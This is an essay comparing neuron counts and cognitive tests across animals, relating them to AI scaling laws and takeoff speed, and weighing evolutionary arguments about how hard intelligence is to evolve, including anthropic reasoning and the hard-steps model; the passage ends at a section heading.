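The neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent developed the isotropic fractionator, a method that makes brain cells easier to count by breaking down the tissue. A researcher cuts a brain hardened in preservative into blocks, weighs them and grinds each one in a detergent solution. *All brains are made of this* describes how the detergent breaks the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei intact. Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells. The researcher shakes the liquid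 until the nuclei spread evenly, counts those in a few tiny samples under a microscope, and multiplies up to the full volume. A stain that marks only the nuclei of neurons then shows what share of the cells are neurons.

Herculano-Houzel and others have now applied the method to more than 200 vertebrate species. Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, give the resulting rules for mammals, where N is the number of neurons in the whole brain:

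Non-primates, including rodents: brain mass ∝ N^1.29

Primates: brain mass ∝ N^1.13

The small difference between the exponents has a larger effect as the number of neurons grows. For ten times as many neurons, a non-primate needs a brain nearly 20 times heavier, and a primate needs one between 13 and 14 times heavier. For a thousand times as many, a non-primate needs a brain about 7,500 times heavier, and a primate needs one about 2,500 times heavier.

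The reason is neuron size. In rodents and most other mammals, species with more neurons also have larger ones on average, so a gram of a big brain contains fewer of them. Primate neurons stayed small as their number grew. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues stress that larger primates avoided this loss of density rather than evolving unusually dense brains. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, compared with roughly 25–30 billion for a brain of the same size that followed the non-primate pattern.

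### Is the human brain an ordinary primate brain?

Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Its mass and its volumes of grey matter (mostly cell bodies) and white matter (mostly long-distance wiring) are what you'd expect for a primate brain with that many neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* adds that its ratio of cortical neurons to neurons in the brainstem and nearby regions is also normal for a primate, and isn't the highest. The total number of neurons is what stands out. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, people have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans, and about twice as many in the cortex. On this account, human ancestors needed enough food to run a bigger primate brain, but didn't need a new kind of brain.

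However, a species can be far from its "expected" number of neurons and still fit the rule. The minke whale in Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues' study had 57.5 billion neurons, while the non-primate rule predicted 38.7 billion. It still counts as a normal non-primate because species differ so widely from the rule's predictions. An error of the same proportion in humans would be over 40 billion neurons, which is more than a gorilla has.

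The number of neurons in the human cortex is also uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies whose averages were 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, so a rule that fits one of these averages well may fit another badly.

A more basic objection is that a count leaves out how the neurons connect and how fast they communicate. In a review quoted by Slate Star Codex, the neuroscientists Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth found that the number of cortical neurons predicts intelligence in mammals best when combined with how densely the neurons are packed, how far apart they are and how fast signals travel between them. They also regard human language as "an additional intelligence amplifier".

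If the human brain's design really is ordinary, the difference in ability between people and gorillas is harder to explain. Either doubling the number of cortical neurons produces an enormous gain in ability, or much of the gain came from something the neuron count doesn't measure, such as language or culture.

### Elephants, whales and parrots

The four measures disagree most about a handful of species.

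| Animal | Brain mass | All neurons | Neurons in the pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Northern minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Gorilla | 0.5 kg | 33 billion | about 8 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

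An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but *The elephant brain in numbers* found that 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex is more than twice as heavy as a human's but has about a third as many neurons. That fits elephants' behaviour fairly well. They have excellent long-term memories, but *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* describes them as less able than chimpanzees at using tools or recognising themselves in mirrors.

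Neuron counts therefore fit the idea that more neurons make an animal more intelligent if we leave out the cerebellum. There are independent reasons to leave it out. Its neurons are mostly tiny cells that help to time and adjust movements, and an elephant may need many of them to control its trunk. But the cerebellum also contributes to human thinking and contains about 80 per cent of human neurons. The case for excluding it rests partly on the fact that doing so produces the ranking we expect.

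Whales were a more serious challenge to the theory. Earlier researchers had counted cells in thin slices and extrapolated, reporting 12.8 billion cortical neurons in the minke whale and 37 billion in the pilot whale, the latter more than twice the human number. Alexander called the pilot whale the problem with an otherwise elegant theory. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues dissolved the right half of a minke whale's brain, including 148 blocks of cortex, and doubled the neuron count. They found 3.2 billion cortical neurons, a quarter of the earlier figure for the minke whale.

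Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues attribute the old figure to poor sampling. The earlier team examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, on average less than one in each small area they inspected. Both teams reached similar totals for the other cells, which are much more numerous and so harder to undersample, making a general failure of the new method unlikely. But the new figure comes from one whale, and Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues had a theory at stake, since they write that the higher counts, if true, would negate the link between cortical neurons and cognition. They predict about 3 billion cortical neurons for the pilot whale, but they extrapolated that number from its relatives.

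Birds are the opposite case. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons in parrots and songbirds, which include crows. *Bird brains* reports that these birds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size, and a larger share of them in the forebrain. Using the same data, *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* gives 1.6 pallial neurons for each cerebellar neuron in parrots and 0.98 in songbirds, compared with 0.26 in mammals. The elephant's ratio is about 0.02. A macaw has more than half as many pallial neurons as a minke whale, though its brain weighs less than a hundredth as much.

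Among these animals, the number of neurons in the pallium best matches most people's impression of which ones are clever. Researchers have tried to replace that impression with measurements from tests.

### Cylinders and puzzle boxes

The largest such test appeared in 2014, when Evan MacLean and colleagues gave 567 animals of 36 species two tasks, which *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes. In one, an animal repeatedly found food in the same place and then watched the experimenter move it; searching the old place counted as an error. In the other, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then substituted a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to still use the open end instead of reaching straight for the visible food. Absolute brain volume predicted success best, while a species' social group size predicted little.

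Most of these species were primates and other mammals. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave the cylinder task to three species from the crow family, and all three did about as well as great apes. A gorilla's brain is roughly 35 times heavier than a raven's, so brain volume can't explain the result. Pallial neuron counts fit the result better, but a gorilla still has six or seven times as many as a raven. Great apes already had top scores, so the task may also be too easy to separate them from ravens.

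More results followed that fit neither measure. Great tits, which are tiny songbirds, scored highly in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*. Cats equalled great apes in *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, and their scores depended on the cylinder's size. Parrots, despite their many pallial neurons, did markedly worse than crows. Yet parrots are among the best animals at refusing a small treat to get a larger one later, which is usually considered a harder form of self-control. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* leaves open whether parrots are bad at restraining a movement or the cylinder task measures this poorly.

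*Self-control has a social role in primates*, a 2025 reanalysis, notes that the original correlation with brain size was significant among monkeys and apes but not among the other mammals (p = 0.71). Monkeys and apes were also the only group that clearly did better than chance in the moved-food task. If most species are guessing, their scores can't show whether a larger brain helps.

Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues gave zoo carnivores from 39 species in nine families a latched box with food inside. Species with large brains for their body size opened it more often, and those with large absolute brain volumes also tended to do better. *Big Cat Coalitions* notes that sociality made no difference. Bears were the most successful family, even though the brown bear has only about a quarter of the cortical neurons expected for the size of its cortex. Opening the box takes strength, suitable paws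 and persistence as well as intelligence, so any of these may have affected the results.

The evidence from birds is more consistent. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* reports that songbird species with larger brains, in absolute or relative terms, solved more problems in captivity. So did species that ornithologists had more often seen using new feeding techniques in the wild. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* summarises another survey, which linked innovation in wild birds to the number of pallial neurons as well as brain size. Because absolute brain size, relative brain size and neuron number rise together, these studies can't establish which of them matters.

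The 2025 review *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* still calls the link between brain size and cognitive ability "highly controversial". The evidence favours some connection, since the brain measures predict success more often than chance would, but it doesn't support a formula for calculating an animal's ability from its neuron count.

### Larger brains among people

Comparing people with one another removes some of these difficulties, because everyone takes the same test and has roughly the same kind of body. Brain-scan studies find a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.3 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, so brain volume accounts for about 4–9 per cent of the variation in scores. Some of the correlation may arise because other factors, such as childhood health, affect both.

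We don't know whether people with more neurons score higher on intelligence tests. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, Alexander remarks that nobody seems to have checked, perhaps because counting neurons means dissolving the brain. But the existing counts suggest that number alone doesn't determine ability. In each of the three studies of the human cortex, some people had at least twice as many neurons as others, and the average person has about twice as many as a gorilla. If number alone determined ability, some healthy adults would differ from each other as much as people differ from gorillas, which they don't. Counting errors must account for part of the spread, but probably not all of it.

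### Why neurons don't add up without limit

Each extra neuron also makes it harder for the others to communicate. Signals travel slowly along axons, the long fibres that connect neurons. At one metre per second, a typical speed for a thin axon without insulation, a signal takes a tenth of a second to cover 10 centimetres. Speed in such an axon rises only with the square root of its diameter, so doubling the speed requires an axon four times as thick, with 16 times the volume. Many axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulator, which reduces the extra thickness needed for a given gain in speed but takes up space itself. Dicke and Roth argue that whales and elephants are only modestly intelligent for their brain size because their axons are slow and their neurons are far apart.

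Wiring takes up room too. Connecting every neuron to every other would take 4,950 connections for a hundred neurons and 499,500 for a thousand, about a hundred times as many. Real brains avoid this by connecting each neuron to only a small fraction of the rest, which leaves a large brain more divided into local regions. The long-distance fibres still grow longer as the brain expands. White matter, which contains these fibres, makes up 44 per cent of the mass of the minke whale's cortex.

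Heat is another constraint, since almost all the energy a brain uses ends up as heat that the blood has to carry away. A brain's volume grows faster than its surface, so larger brains are harder to cool. Whales may instead have trouble keeping their brains warm. The neuroscientist Paul Manger, one of Avelino‐de‐Souza's co-authors, has proposed that whales evolved large brains as protection against heat loss when the oceans cooled. Over half of the support cells in the minke whale's white matter contain proteins thought to generate heat. If Manger is right, part of a whale's brain is there to produce heat, which is one more reason to distrust brain mass as a measure of intelligence.

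Brains can reduce delay and bulky wiring by making everything smaller, as birds' brains have, but noise limits how far this can go. Ions cross an axon's membrane through pores called channels, which sometimes open at random. A thick axon has so many channels that these random openings have little effect, but in an axon thinner than about 0.1 micrometres, a single opening can let in enough charge to start a false signal.

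A brain larger than a human's is still possible. But thickening the axons to speed up signals makes the brain bigger and the distances longer, while thinning them to save space makes signals slower and less reliable. As brains grow, each additional neuron should therefore add less intelligence, unless the wiring also improves.

### The neuron ladder

Christiano nonetheless suggested comparing AI with what evolution achieved with brains of each size. In a podcast interview, he listed insects, small fish, lizards, rats, crows, primates and humans, with each step representing roughly a tenfold increase in computation. Alexander made a similar argument based on neurons. He wrote that if AI systems are doing the same thing as animal brains, their abilities may scale "linearly-ish with available computing power", which by his figures grew tenfold every 5 to 12 years.

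Total neuron counts only roughly match a ranking of animals by intelligence. A honeybee has about 1 million neurons, a frog 16 million, a pigeon 310 million, a dog 2.25 billion, a chimpanzee 28 billion and a human 86 billion. These steps are factors of 16, 19, 7, 12 and 3. The step from chimpanzee to human is the smallest, although it covers the difference that matters most for takeoff. Elephants also have more neurons than humans. Counting only pallial neurons puts elephants below humans, but it excludes honeybees, which have no pallium.

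It is even harder to judge how much intelligence each step adds. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019), on which Alexander drew, asked 83 people to rate descriptions of how four unnamed animals behave in the wild. One bird and one primate had similar numbers of neurons, and the other bird and primate had twice as many. On balance, participants rated the second pair as more intelligent, mainly because those animals used tools. This mildly supports comparing birds with primates by neuron count, but the survey measured what people find impressive and covered only a single doubling.

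A brain's abilities also depend on what evolution selected it for. In a later interview, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Christiano notes that humans never faced much selection for playing board games. He guesses that evolution could have produced much smaller animals that played them much better. A species' intelligence ranking therefore reflects how well it does the things its ancestors needed to do, plus any other abilities that came with them.

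Even if the ladder is sound, its two versions imply different takeoffs. In Christiano's version, ability rises by one step for each tenfold increase in computing power, so steady exponential growth in computing power brings steady progress. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is about half a step, which would take between two and a half and six years at Alexander's pace. Alexander's wording, taken literally, means that ten times the computing power brings ten times the ability, so ability would also grow exponentially. Nobody can tell which version fits the animals better, because there is no agreed scale for intelligence. Neither version predicts how fast computing power would grow once AI systems were helping to increase it.

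It is also unclear what an AI developer should count in place of neurons. Wiblin and Harris's interview covers an OpenAI estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in six years. That is five and a half tenfold steps, more than the difference in neuron count between a honeybee and a human, yet AI plainly did not advance from a honeybee's intelligence to a human's by 2018. But training computation depends on the size of the network multiplied by the amount of data. If both grew equally, the networks became about 550 times larger, which is fewer than three tenfold steps.

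Astral Codex Ten treats neurons as roughly equivalent to parameters, the adjustable numbers in an artificial network. But a parameter sets the strength of one connection, so it is closer to a synapse, the junction between two neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and at least a thousand times as many synapses, so a network with 86 billion parameters has as many parameters as the brain has neurons, but at most a thousandth as many as it has synapses.

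### What AI scaling laws measure

AI developers don't need animals to study the effects of size, because they can train networks of different sizes and compare them. The resulting scaling laws seem at first to confirm the ladder, since larger networks do better in a regular way. What improves so regularly is the loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. The standard formula is:

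L = ε + A / p^a + B / d^b

Here L is the loss, p is the number of parameters and d is the amount of training data. A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the results, and ε is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data became.

Published values for a and b are around 0.3. If both are exactly 0.3, a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data uses a hundred times the computation and has half the avoidable error. If the avoidable error starts at 0.8, successive hundredfold increases in computation reduce it to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Each increase removes half as much error as the one before, so the returns on size, measured by loss, clearly diminish. Whether the returns in ability also diminish depends on what the remaining errors are. Early reductions in loss may come from learning grammar and common phrases, and a much smaller reduction later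 may come from learning to follow an argument.

Attempts to predict ability directly have been less successful. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data on how performance in particular tasks changes as loss falls, and found that it closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Other researchers have found that as models grow, some abilities appear suddenly, some get worse, and some get worse before they improve. So even if loss falls smoothly, the abilities that matter for takeoff could rise either gradually or abruptly.

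According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), models with the same loss have the same abilities, even when their size and design differ, as long as they learned from the same data. Researchers can't hold the data constant across animals. A raven and a gorilla differ in their senses, bodies and experiences, and in what selection prepared them to learn, so comparing their neuron counts is like comparing two models trained on different data.

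Lourie and colleagues' own experiments suggest the comparison has another weakness that could hide a real effect of size. They trained small networks of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied the settings that control training, such as how strongly the network adjusts to each error. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. One emerged at 64 combinations and was accurate at 256. Size had a regular effect, but they could see it only by comparing the best-tuned network of each size. Selection tunes a brain to its owner's way of life, which seldom involves tasks like reaching into a transparent cylinder. The scatter in animal test scores therefore doesn't rule out a similarly regular benefit from more neurons.

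## Why did high intelligence evolve in so few lineages?

Biologists have named more than a million animal species, but only about a thousand belong to the groups best known for flexible problem-solving: apes, some monkeys, toothed whales, elephants, crows, parrots and octopuses. This rarity suggests that high intelligence is hard to evolve or seldom useful. However, these groups are spread widely across the animal kingdom, which suggests that evolution can reach high intelligence from very different starting points.

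### The clever lineages and their ancestors

The longer ago the last common ancestor of two intelligent animals lived, the less of their intelligence they probably inherited from it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) use this in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* to examine what evolution implies about how hard it is to build AI. The dates below for elephants, crows and octopuses are from their paper, and those for monkeys and whales are rough.

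| Group | Last ancestor shared with humans | Examples of what they do |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | about 6 million years ago | make and use tools |
| Capuchin monkeys | about 40 million years ago | crack nuts with stones |
| Toothed whales | about 90 million years ago | learn hunting methods from each other |
| Elephants | about 100 million years ago | use tools, compare quantities |
| Crows and parrots | about 300 million years ago | bend wire into hooks, open guarded bins |
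| Octopuses | at least 560 million years ago | solve puzzles, unscrew jar lids |

The ancestor that people share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system, so octopus intelligence is the clearest case of an independent origin. Elephants, whales and primates descend from small early mammals with modest brains, so large brains probably evolved separately in each line. Counting crows and parrots as two origins is risky because they are fairly close relatives among birds and may have inherited some of the same advantages.

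The ranking of these animals is also uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that puts elephants level with great apes, but the genetic review in the previous section put them below chimpanzees. Even so, by a cautious count, complex cognition evolved at least three times, in octopuses, birds and mammals, provided that birds and mammals did not inherit it from a common ancestor.

### Did birds and mammals inherit the same circuits?

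The mammalian neocortex has six orderly layers of neurons. Birds have clusters of neurons instead, so early anatomists concluded that most bird behaviour was reflex. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) recounts how Harvey Karten overturned this view in the 1960s. He traced the connections in the dorsal ventricular ridge, a part of the bird pallium, and found circuits much like those of the neocortex. Karten concluded that mammals and birds had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor, a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and concluded that the circuits had evolved separately, because the two structures grow from different areas of the embryonic pallium.

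Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 brought new evidence. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, compared chicks, geckos and mice. In all three animals, one group of neurons receives signals from the senses, a second combines them and a third sends the result out of the pallium. The researchers injected chick embryos at three stages of development with a chemical that labels newly formed cells, then looked at where the labelled neurons ended up.

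The chick's circuit formed in a different order from the mouse's. In the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, the neurons that receive sensory signals formed first, but in the mouse, other cortical neurons formed before them. The last neurons to form in the mouse cortex combine signals, while the last to form in the chick's ridge play no part in sensory processing. Geckos have one circuit that forms as in mammals and another that forms as in birds.

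The chick and mouse also differed in which genes their excitatory neurons (those that activate other neurons) used. Their inhibitory neurons, which quieten others, were much more alike. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, by Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues, reports a similar pattern, although excitatory neurons in and around the hippocampus, a region important for memory, had changed little. In the third paper, Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues found that mice, chickens and humans share some stretches of DNA that influence how the neocortex or its bird counterpart develops.

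Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits evolved separately and converged. They assume that circuits inherited from a common ancestor must also develop in the same way, which not all biologists accept. The experts Quanta Magazine interviewed disagreed about whether the results favoured Puelles or Karten. The results also come from chicks, geckos and mice rather than from crows and apes, whose intelligence needs explaining. Still, the evidence favours separate origins for the circuits that crows and apes later expanded. But both groups began with a pallium, similar inhibitory neurons and some of the same regulatory DNA, so the whole design did not have to evolve twice.

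### Social life, diet, seasons and parental care

If evolution could produce such circuits more than once, clever animals may be rare because a large brain is seldom worth having. Biologists have proposed several conditions that make one worthwhile.

The best-known explanation is social life. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) describes Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, which holds that primates evolved larger brains to manage complex relationships. Dunbar found that primates living in larger groups had a larger neocortex. Later tests have been less favourable, and sociality explained little in the studies of primate brain size, self-control and puzzle boxes described earlier. Defenders can reply that the complexity of relationships matters more than the number of companions, but complexity is much harder to measure.

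A rich, steady diet has been a better explanation for high intelligence among primates, though the diet may be partly a result of intelligence. Many animals also eat rich food without being intelligent.

Variable environments could favour animals that can work out what to do when conditions change. Klotz cites work by Daniel Sol and colleagues showing that birds with relatively large brains die at lower rates in the wild. But the results on seasonal habitats in the section on energy were mixed, since scarcity also makes a brain harder to feed. The philosopher Kim Sterelny's distinction between "transparent" and "translucent" environments may help explain this. In a transparent environment, a simple response to a simple signal is enough, whereas in a translucent one signals are misleading or incomplete, and an animal benefits from working out what lies behind them. On this view, a harsh winter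 would favour intelligence only if a cleverer animal could find food that others miss.

The idea that parental provisioning (feeding the young) helps explain high intelligence has some support from cichlids and carnivores but little from primates. Provisioning may matter less because it favors intelligence than because it helps animals avoid the slow reproduction that usually comes with a large brain.

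### Populations that recover too slowly

Isler and van Schaik argue that the slow reproduction of large-brained animals sets an upper limit on brain size. Every population occasionally loses members to drought, disease or bad winters, and if it can't replace them before the next disaster, it shrinks until it dies out. They call the limit a "grey ceiling", after the brain's grey matter.

A small difference in growth rate can decide whether a population survives. Suppose a drought kills half of a population every 25 years. If the population grows by 3 per cent a year between droughts, it slightly more than doubles and recovers fully. If a larger brain reduces growth to 2 per cent, the population increases by only 64 per cent, so it starts each cycle 18 per cent smaller than the last. After a century it is less than half its original size. A cleverer animal may survive droughts better, which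 would raise the ceiling on brain size. The outcome depends on whether the lives saved make up for the births lost.

Shared care raises the ceiling on brain size by allowing mothers to reproduce faster. In most bird species, both parents feed the chicks. Human mothers get help from relatives and other group members, so they can have children closer together than chimpanzees do. Great ape mothers raise their young with little help. On this account, even if their ancestors had the genetic variation for larger brains and would have benefited from them, they could still have been unable to evolve them.

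Klotz cites a 2016 study by Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues that supports part of this argument. They found that larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. But hunting and habitat loss now cause much of that risk, so today's endangered species may not resemble those that died out before people spread across the world. Elephants and whales also reproduce slowly but have survived, because few predators can kill a healthy adult and their populations therefore have fewer losses to replace.

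### The octopus as a test case

Octopuses lack most of the conditions that supposedly produce large brains. Most species live for only a year or two, and adults are largely solitary. A female typically lays many eggs, guards them until they hatch and then dies, so the young feed themselves. Complex social life, long childhoods and parental provisioning therefore can't be necessary for intelligence in general, even if they mattered for mammals and birds.

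The demographic limit fits octopuses better, because it applies only to animals whose large brains make them reproduce slowly. An octopus can lose nearly all its offspring and still replace itself. It is also cold-blooded, so its nervous tissue uses less energy than a mammal's. Intelligence may have been useful to octopuses because they hunt varied prey and have lost the outer shell that protects many other molluscs. A soft-bodied animal with many predators may gain a lot from flexible behaviour, but this explanation is hard to test.

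Shulman and Bostrom point out that an animal likely to die soon has less time to benefit from learning. Octopuses are intelligent despite their short lives, but a short life may limit what intelligence can achieve. A young octopus never meets its mother, so it can't learn from her. Even much cleverer octopuses would struggle to develop cumulative culture.

### Does intelligence help a lineage survive?

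Klotz makes a broader case against assuming that intelligence is valuable. He measures success by how long a lineage lasts, because this standard doesn't favour the things people are good at. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria (photosynthetic bacteria) for at least 2.7 billion. Neither has general intelligence. Intelligence also did not obviously help animals survive mass extinctions. The animals that survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water. Mammal brains grew larger only afterwards.

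Klotz also argues that human intelligence threatens humanity's survival, because it has produced nuclear weapons and may produce engineered pandemics. He calls this the existential risk paradox and says no other survival strategy endangers the species that uses it. He concludes that the long-term survival value of general intelligence is unproven and may be negative.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is misleading because it sets one species against a group of related genera. No living horseshoe crab species is close to 450 million years old. More fundamentally, the human and horseshoe crab lineages are equally old, since both descend from the same early animal, though the horseshoe crab's has changed much less in form. Klotz's examples are also all survivors, and many lineages without much intelligence have died out.

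The evidence from mass extinctions is weak for a different reason. Klotz notes that intelligence isn't among the traits that palaeontologists connect with survival. This is evidence against intelligence only if palaeontologists tested for it, and intelligence is hard to measure from fossils. No animal alive during those extinctions could have foreseen an asteroid or stored food for a decade, as Klotz partly concedes.

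Traits other than intelligence have also endangered life on a large scale. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) describes how oxygen from cyanobacteria transformed the atmosphere about 2.45 billion years ago. The change probably removed greenhouse gases and helped cause ice ages in which ice nearly reached the equator. Cyanobacteria survived, but they had no foresight of how they were changing the conditions on which life depended.

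Klotz's claim that 300,000 years is too short to show that human intelligence will last is better supported. But the speed of takeoff concerns capability, not how long a species survives. A species that invented computers and then destroyed itself would still have been highly capable. If Klotz is right about survival value, that is another reason intelligence could be rare without being hard to produce, which would weaken the case for expecting slow AI progress. He also suggests that AI could become dangerous far faster than humanity did, but his evidence about the survival of species can't show how fast.

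### What our own existence can tell us

Shulman and Bostrom explain that intelligence could be extremely hard to evolve even though it evolved on Earth. Suppose ten million planets have life. If intelligence is easy to evolve, half of them produce a civilisation, for a total of five million. If it is hard, only one in a million does, for a total of ten. In both cases every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet, so our finding this on Earth doesn't show which case is true.

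Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. One rule, the self-sampling assumption, is to reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. Another, the self-indication assumption, is to also count your existence as evidence for theories on which there are more observers like you.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. Heads creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and tails creates a thousand in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You are one of them and don't yet know your room number. Under self-sampling alone, heads and tails are equally likely. If you then learn that you are in room 7, the probability of heads rises to 100/101, because your chance of being in that room is 1 in 10 after heads but only 1 in 1,000 after tails. If you add self-indication, you start out considering tails 100 times as likely as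 heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning that you are in room 7 then brings you back to even odds.

The two rules also lead to different conclusions about the planets. If you start out thinking that easy and hard evolution are equally likely, your existence leaves those odds unchanged under self-sampling, with all civilisations as the reference class. Under self-indication, easy evolution becomes 500,000 times as likely as hard evolution, because it produces five million civilisations rather than ten.

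Self-indication thus strongly supports the view that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, but many people distrust it because it can overwhelm almost any evidence. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1000 if it is hard to evolve, and the rule would still favour easy evolution if the biological evidence were a trillion trillion to one against it. Self-indication also makes you certain that infinitely many observers like you exist, if you gave that any chance to begin with. The weakness of self-sampling is that its answers can depend on which observers you include in the reference class. Without agreement on which rule to use, we can't use the fact that humans evolved to settle how hard it was for human intelligence to evolve.

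### Why crows and octopuses are better evidence

Observers must be intelligent to ask how intelligence evolved, but their planet need not also contain clever crows or octopuses. Under self-sampling, other lineages are therefore evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Suppose crow-like intelligence appears outside the observers' own lineage on every planet with observers if it is easy to evolve, and on 1 per cent of them if it is hard. Finding it on Earth then multiplies the odds that it is easy rather than hard by 100.

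In slides published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, Shulman gives three possible explanations of why intelligence evolved repeatedly from wormlike ancestors. First, human-level intelligence may also be fairly easy to evolve. Second, there may be a hard step between people and animals such as crows, chimpanzees and octopuses. Third, those ancestors may have had an unusually good basic design for a nervous system, and we see the results because planets without that luck have no observers.

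The pallium studies are relevant to this last explanation because they found shared cells and DNA underlying the separate circuits of birds and mammals. Some early luck could therefore have helped both. Octopuses share much less with us, but even they inherited neurons from the wormlike ancestor. Similarly, eyes have evolved many times but rely on light-sensitive proteins and control genes inherited from a common ancestor.

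Another difficulty is that similar behaviour may come from very different mechanisms. A chess program beats people at chess, but its methods may be useless for anything else. A crow's brain could likewise be a design that works well only up to a certain level of ability. In that case, we could learn little from its evolution about how hard it is to reach human abilities.

The absence of another technological species isn't strong evidence that high intelligence is hard to evolve, either. Human ancestors and their relatives competed for similar resources, and people now occupy the niche another such species would need. The first technological species on any planet will also find no earlier one.

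### The hard steps model

The timing of our evolution may show how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, which our existence alone can't. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that humans appeared suspiciously late in the period during which Earth can support life. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would probably be on a younger planet, whereas if it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, the few successes will tend to come late. Carter proposed that evolution had to pass through one or more "hard steps", which he describes in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) as essential steps that are "against the odds within the allowed time".

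The economist Robin Hanson compared this to picking locks. Suppose someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Almost everyone fails. In the rare successes, the two easy locks take about as long as expected, but the three hard ones each take perhaps a quarter of an hour. A lock that normally takes a million years would also take about that long in a successful attempt. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how hard a hard step was from the time it took.

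For *n* hard steps in a habitable period *t*, the expected time of step number *m* is:

Expected time = m · t / (n + 1)

The steps are evenly spaced on average, with a gap of the same length between the last step and the end of the habitable period. Watson takes humans to have appeared 80 per cent of the way through a habitable period of about 5.7 billion years. Four steps fit this best, because 4/(4 + 1) is 0.8. This is a loose estimate, since individual planets vary widely around the average.

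*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) argues that the evolution of human intelligence may not have depended on any "hard steps", meaning highly improbable events. The five usual candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which proponents of the model treat as a sign that it was improbable. But some may have evolved several times, with only one lineage surviving. The first lineage may also have prevented a second by taking over the available resources or changing the environment. Early life, for instance, eventually added so much oxygen to the atmosphere that it destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

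Mills and colleagues propose that humans evolved late because Earth's environment had to become suitable first. People need at least 53–59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of Earth's history. Oxygen can't explain why humans then took another 400 million years to appear, however, and Mills and colleagues present their account as a testable alternative rather than a refutation.

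Later in 2025, Watson defended a version of the model with fewer steps. He accepts that the environment caused long delays, and assumes that after some steps the next could not happen for a period. If the delays add up to 1.5 billion years, the best fit falls from four steps to between two and three. His favoured candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells, followed by the combination of traits that distinguishes humans. He includes humans because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. If Watson is right, oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life should be extremely rare on other planets, whereas Mills and colleagues' account implies that they should be common on long-lived planets with life.

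The dispute has limited bearing on AI because most of the proposed steps, such as the evolution of photosynthesis and complex cells, have nothing to do with brains, and AI developers don't need to repeat them. Of the eight sets of candidate steps that Mills and colleagues compared, only one lists animal intelligence as a separate hard step, though all eight include the origin of humans.

The model also makes it unlikely that human evolution contained many hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there was at most one in the six million years since the split from chimpanzees. If there were four hard steps and the last produced humans, the chance that any of the other three also fell within those six million years is about 0.4 per cent. But the model does not limit how improbable that last step was.

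### What evolved many times and what evolved once

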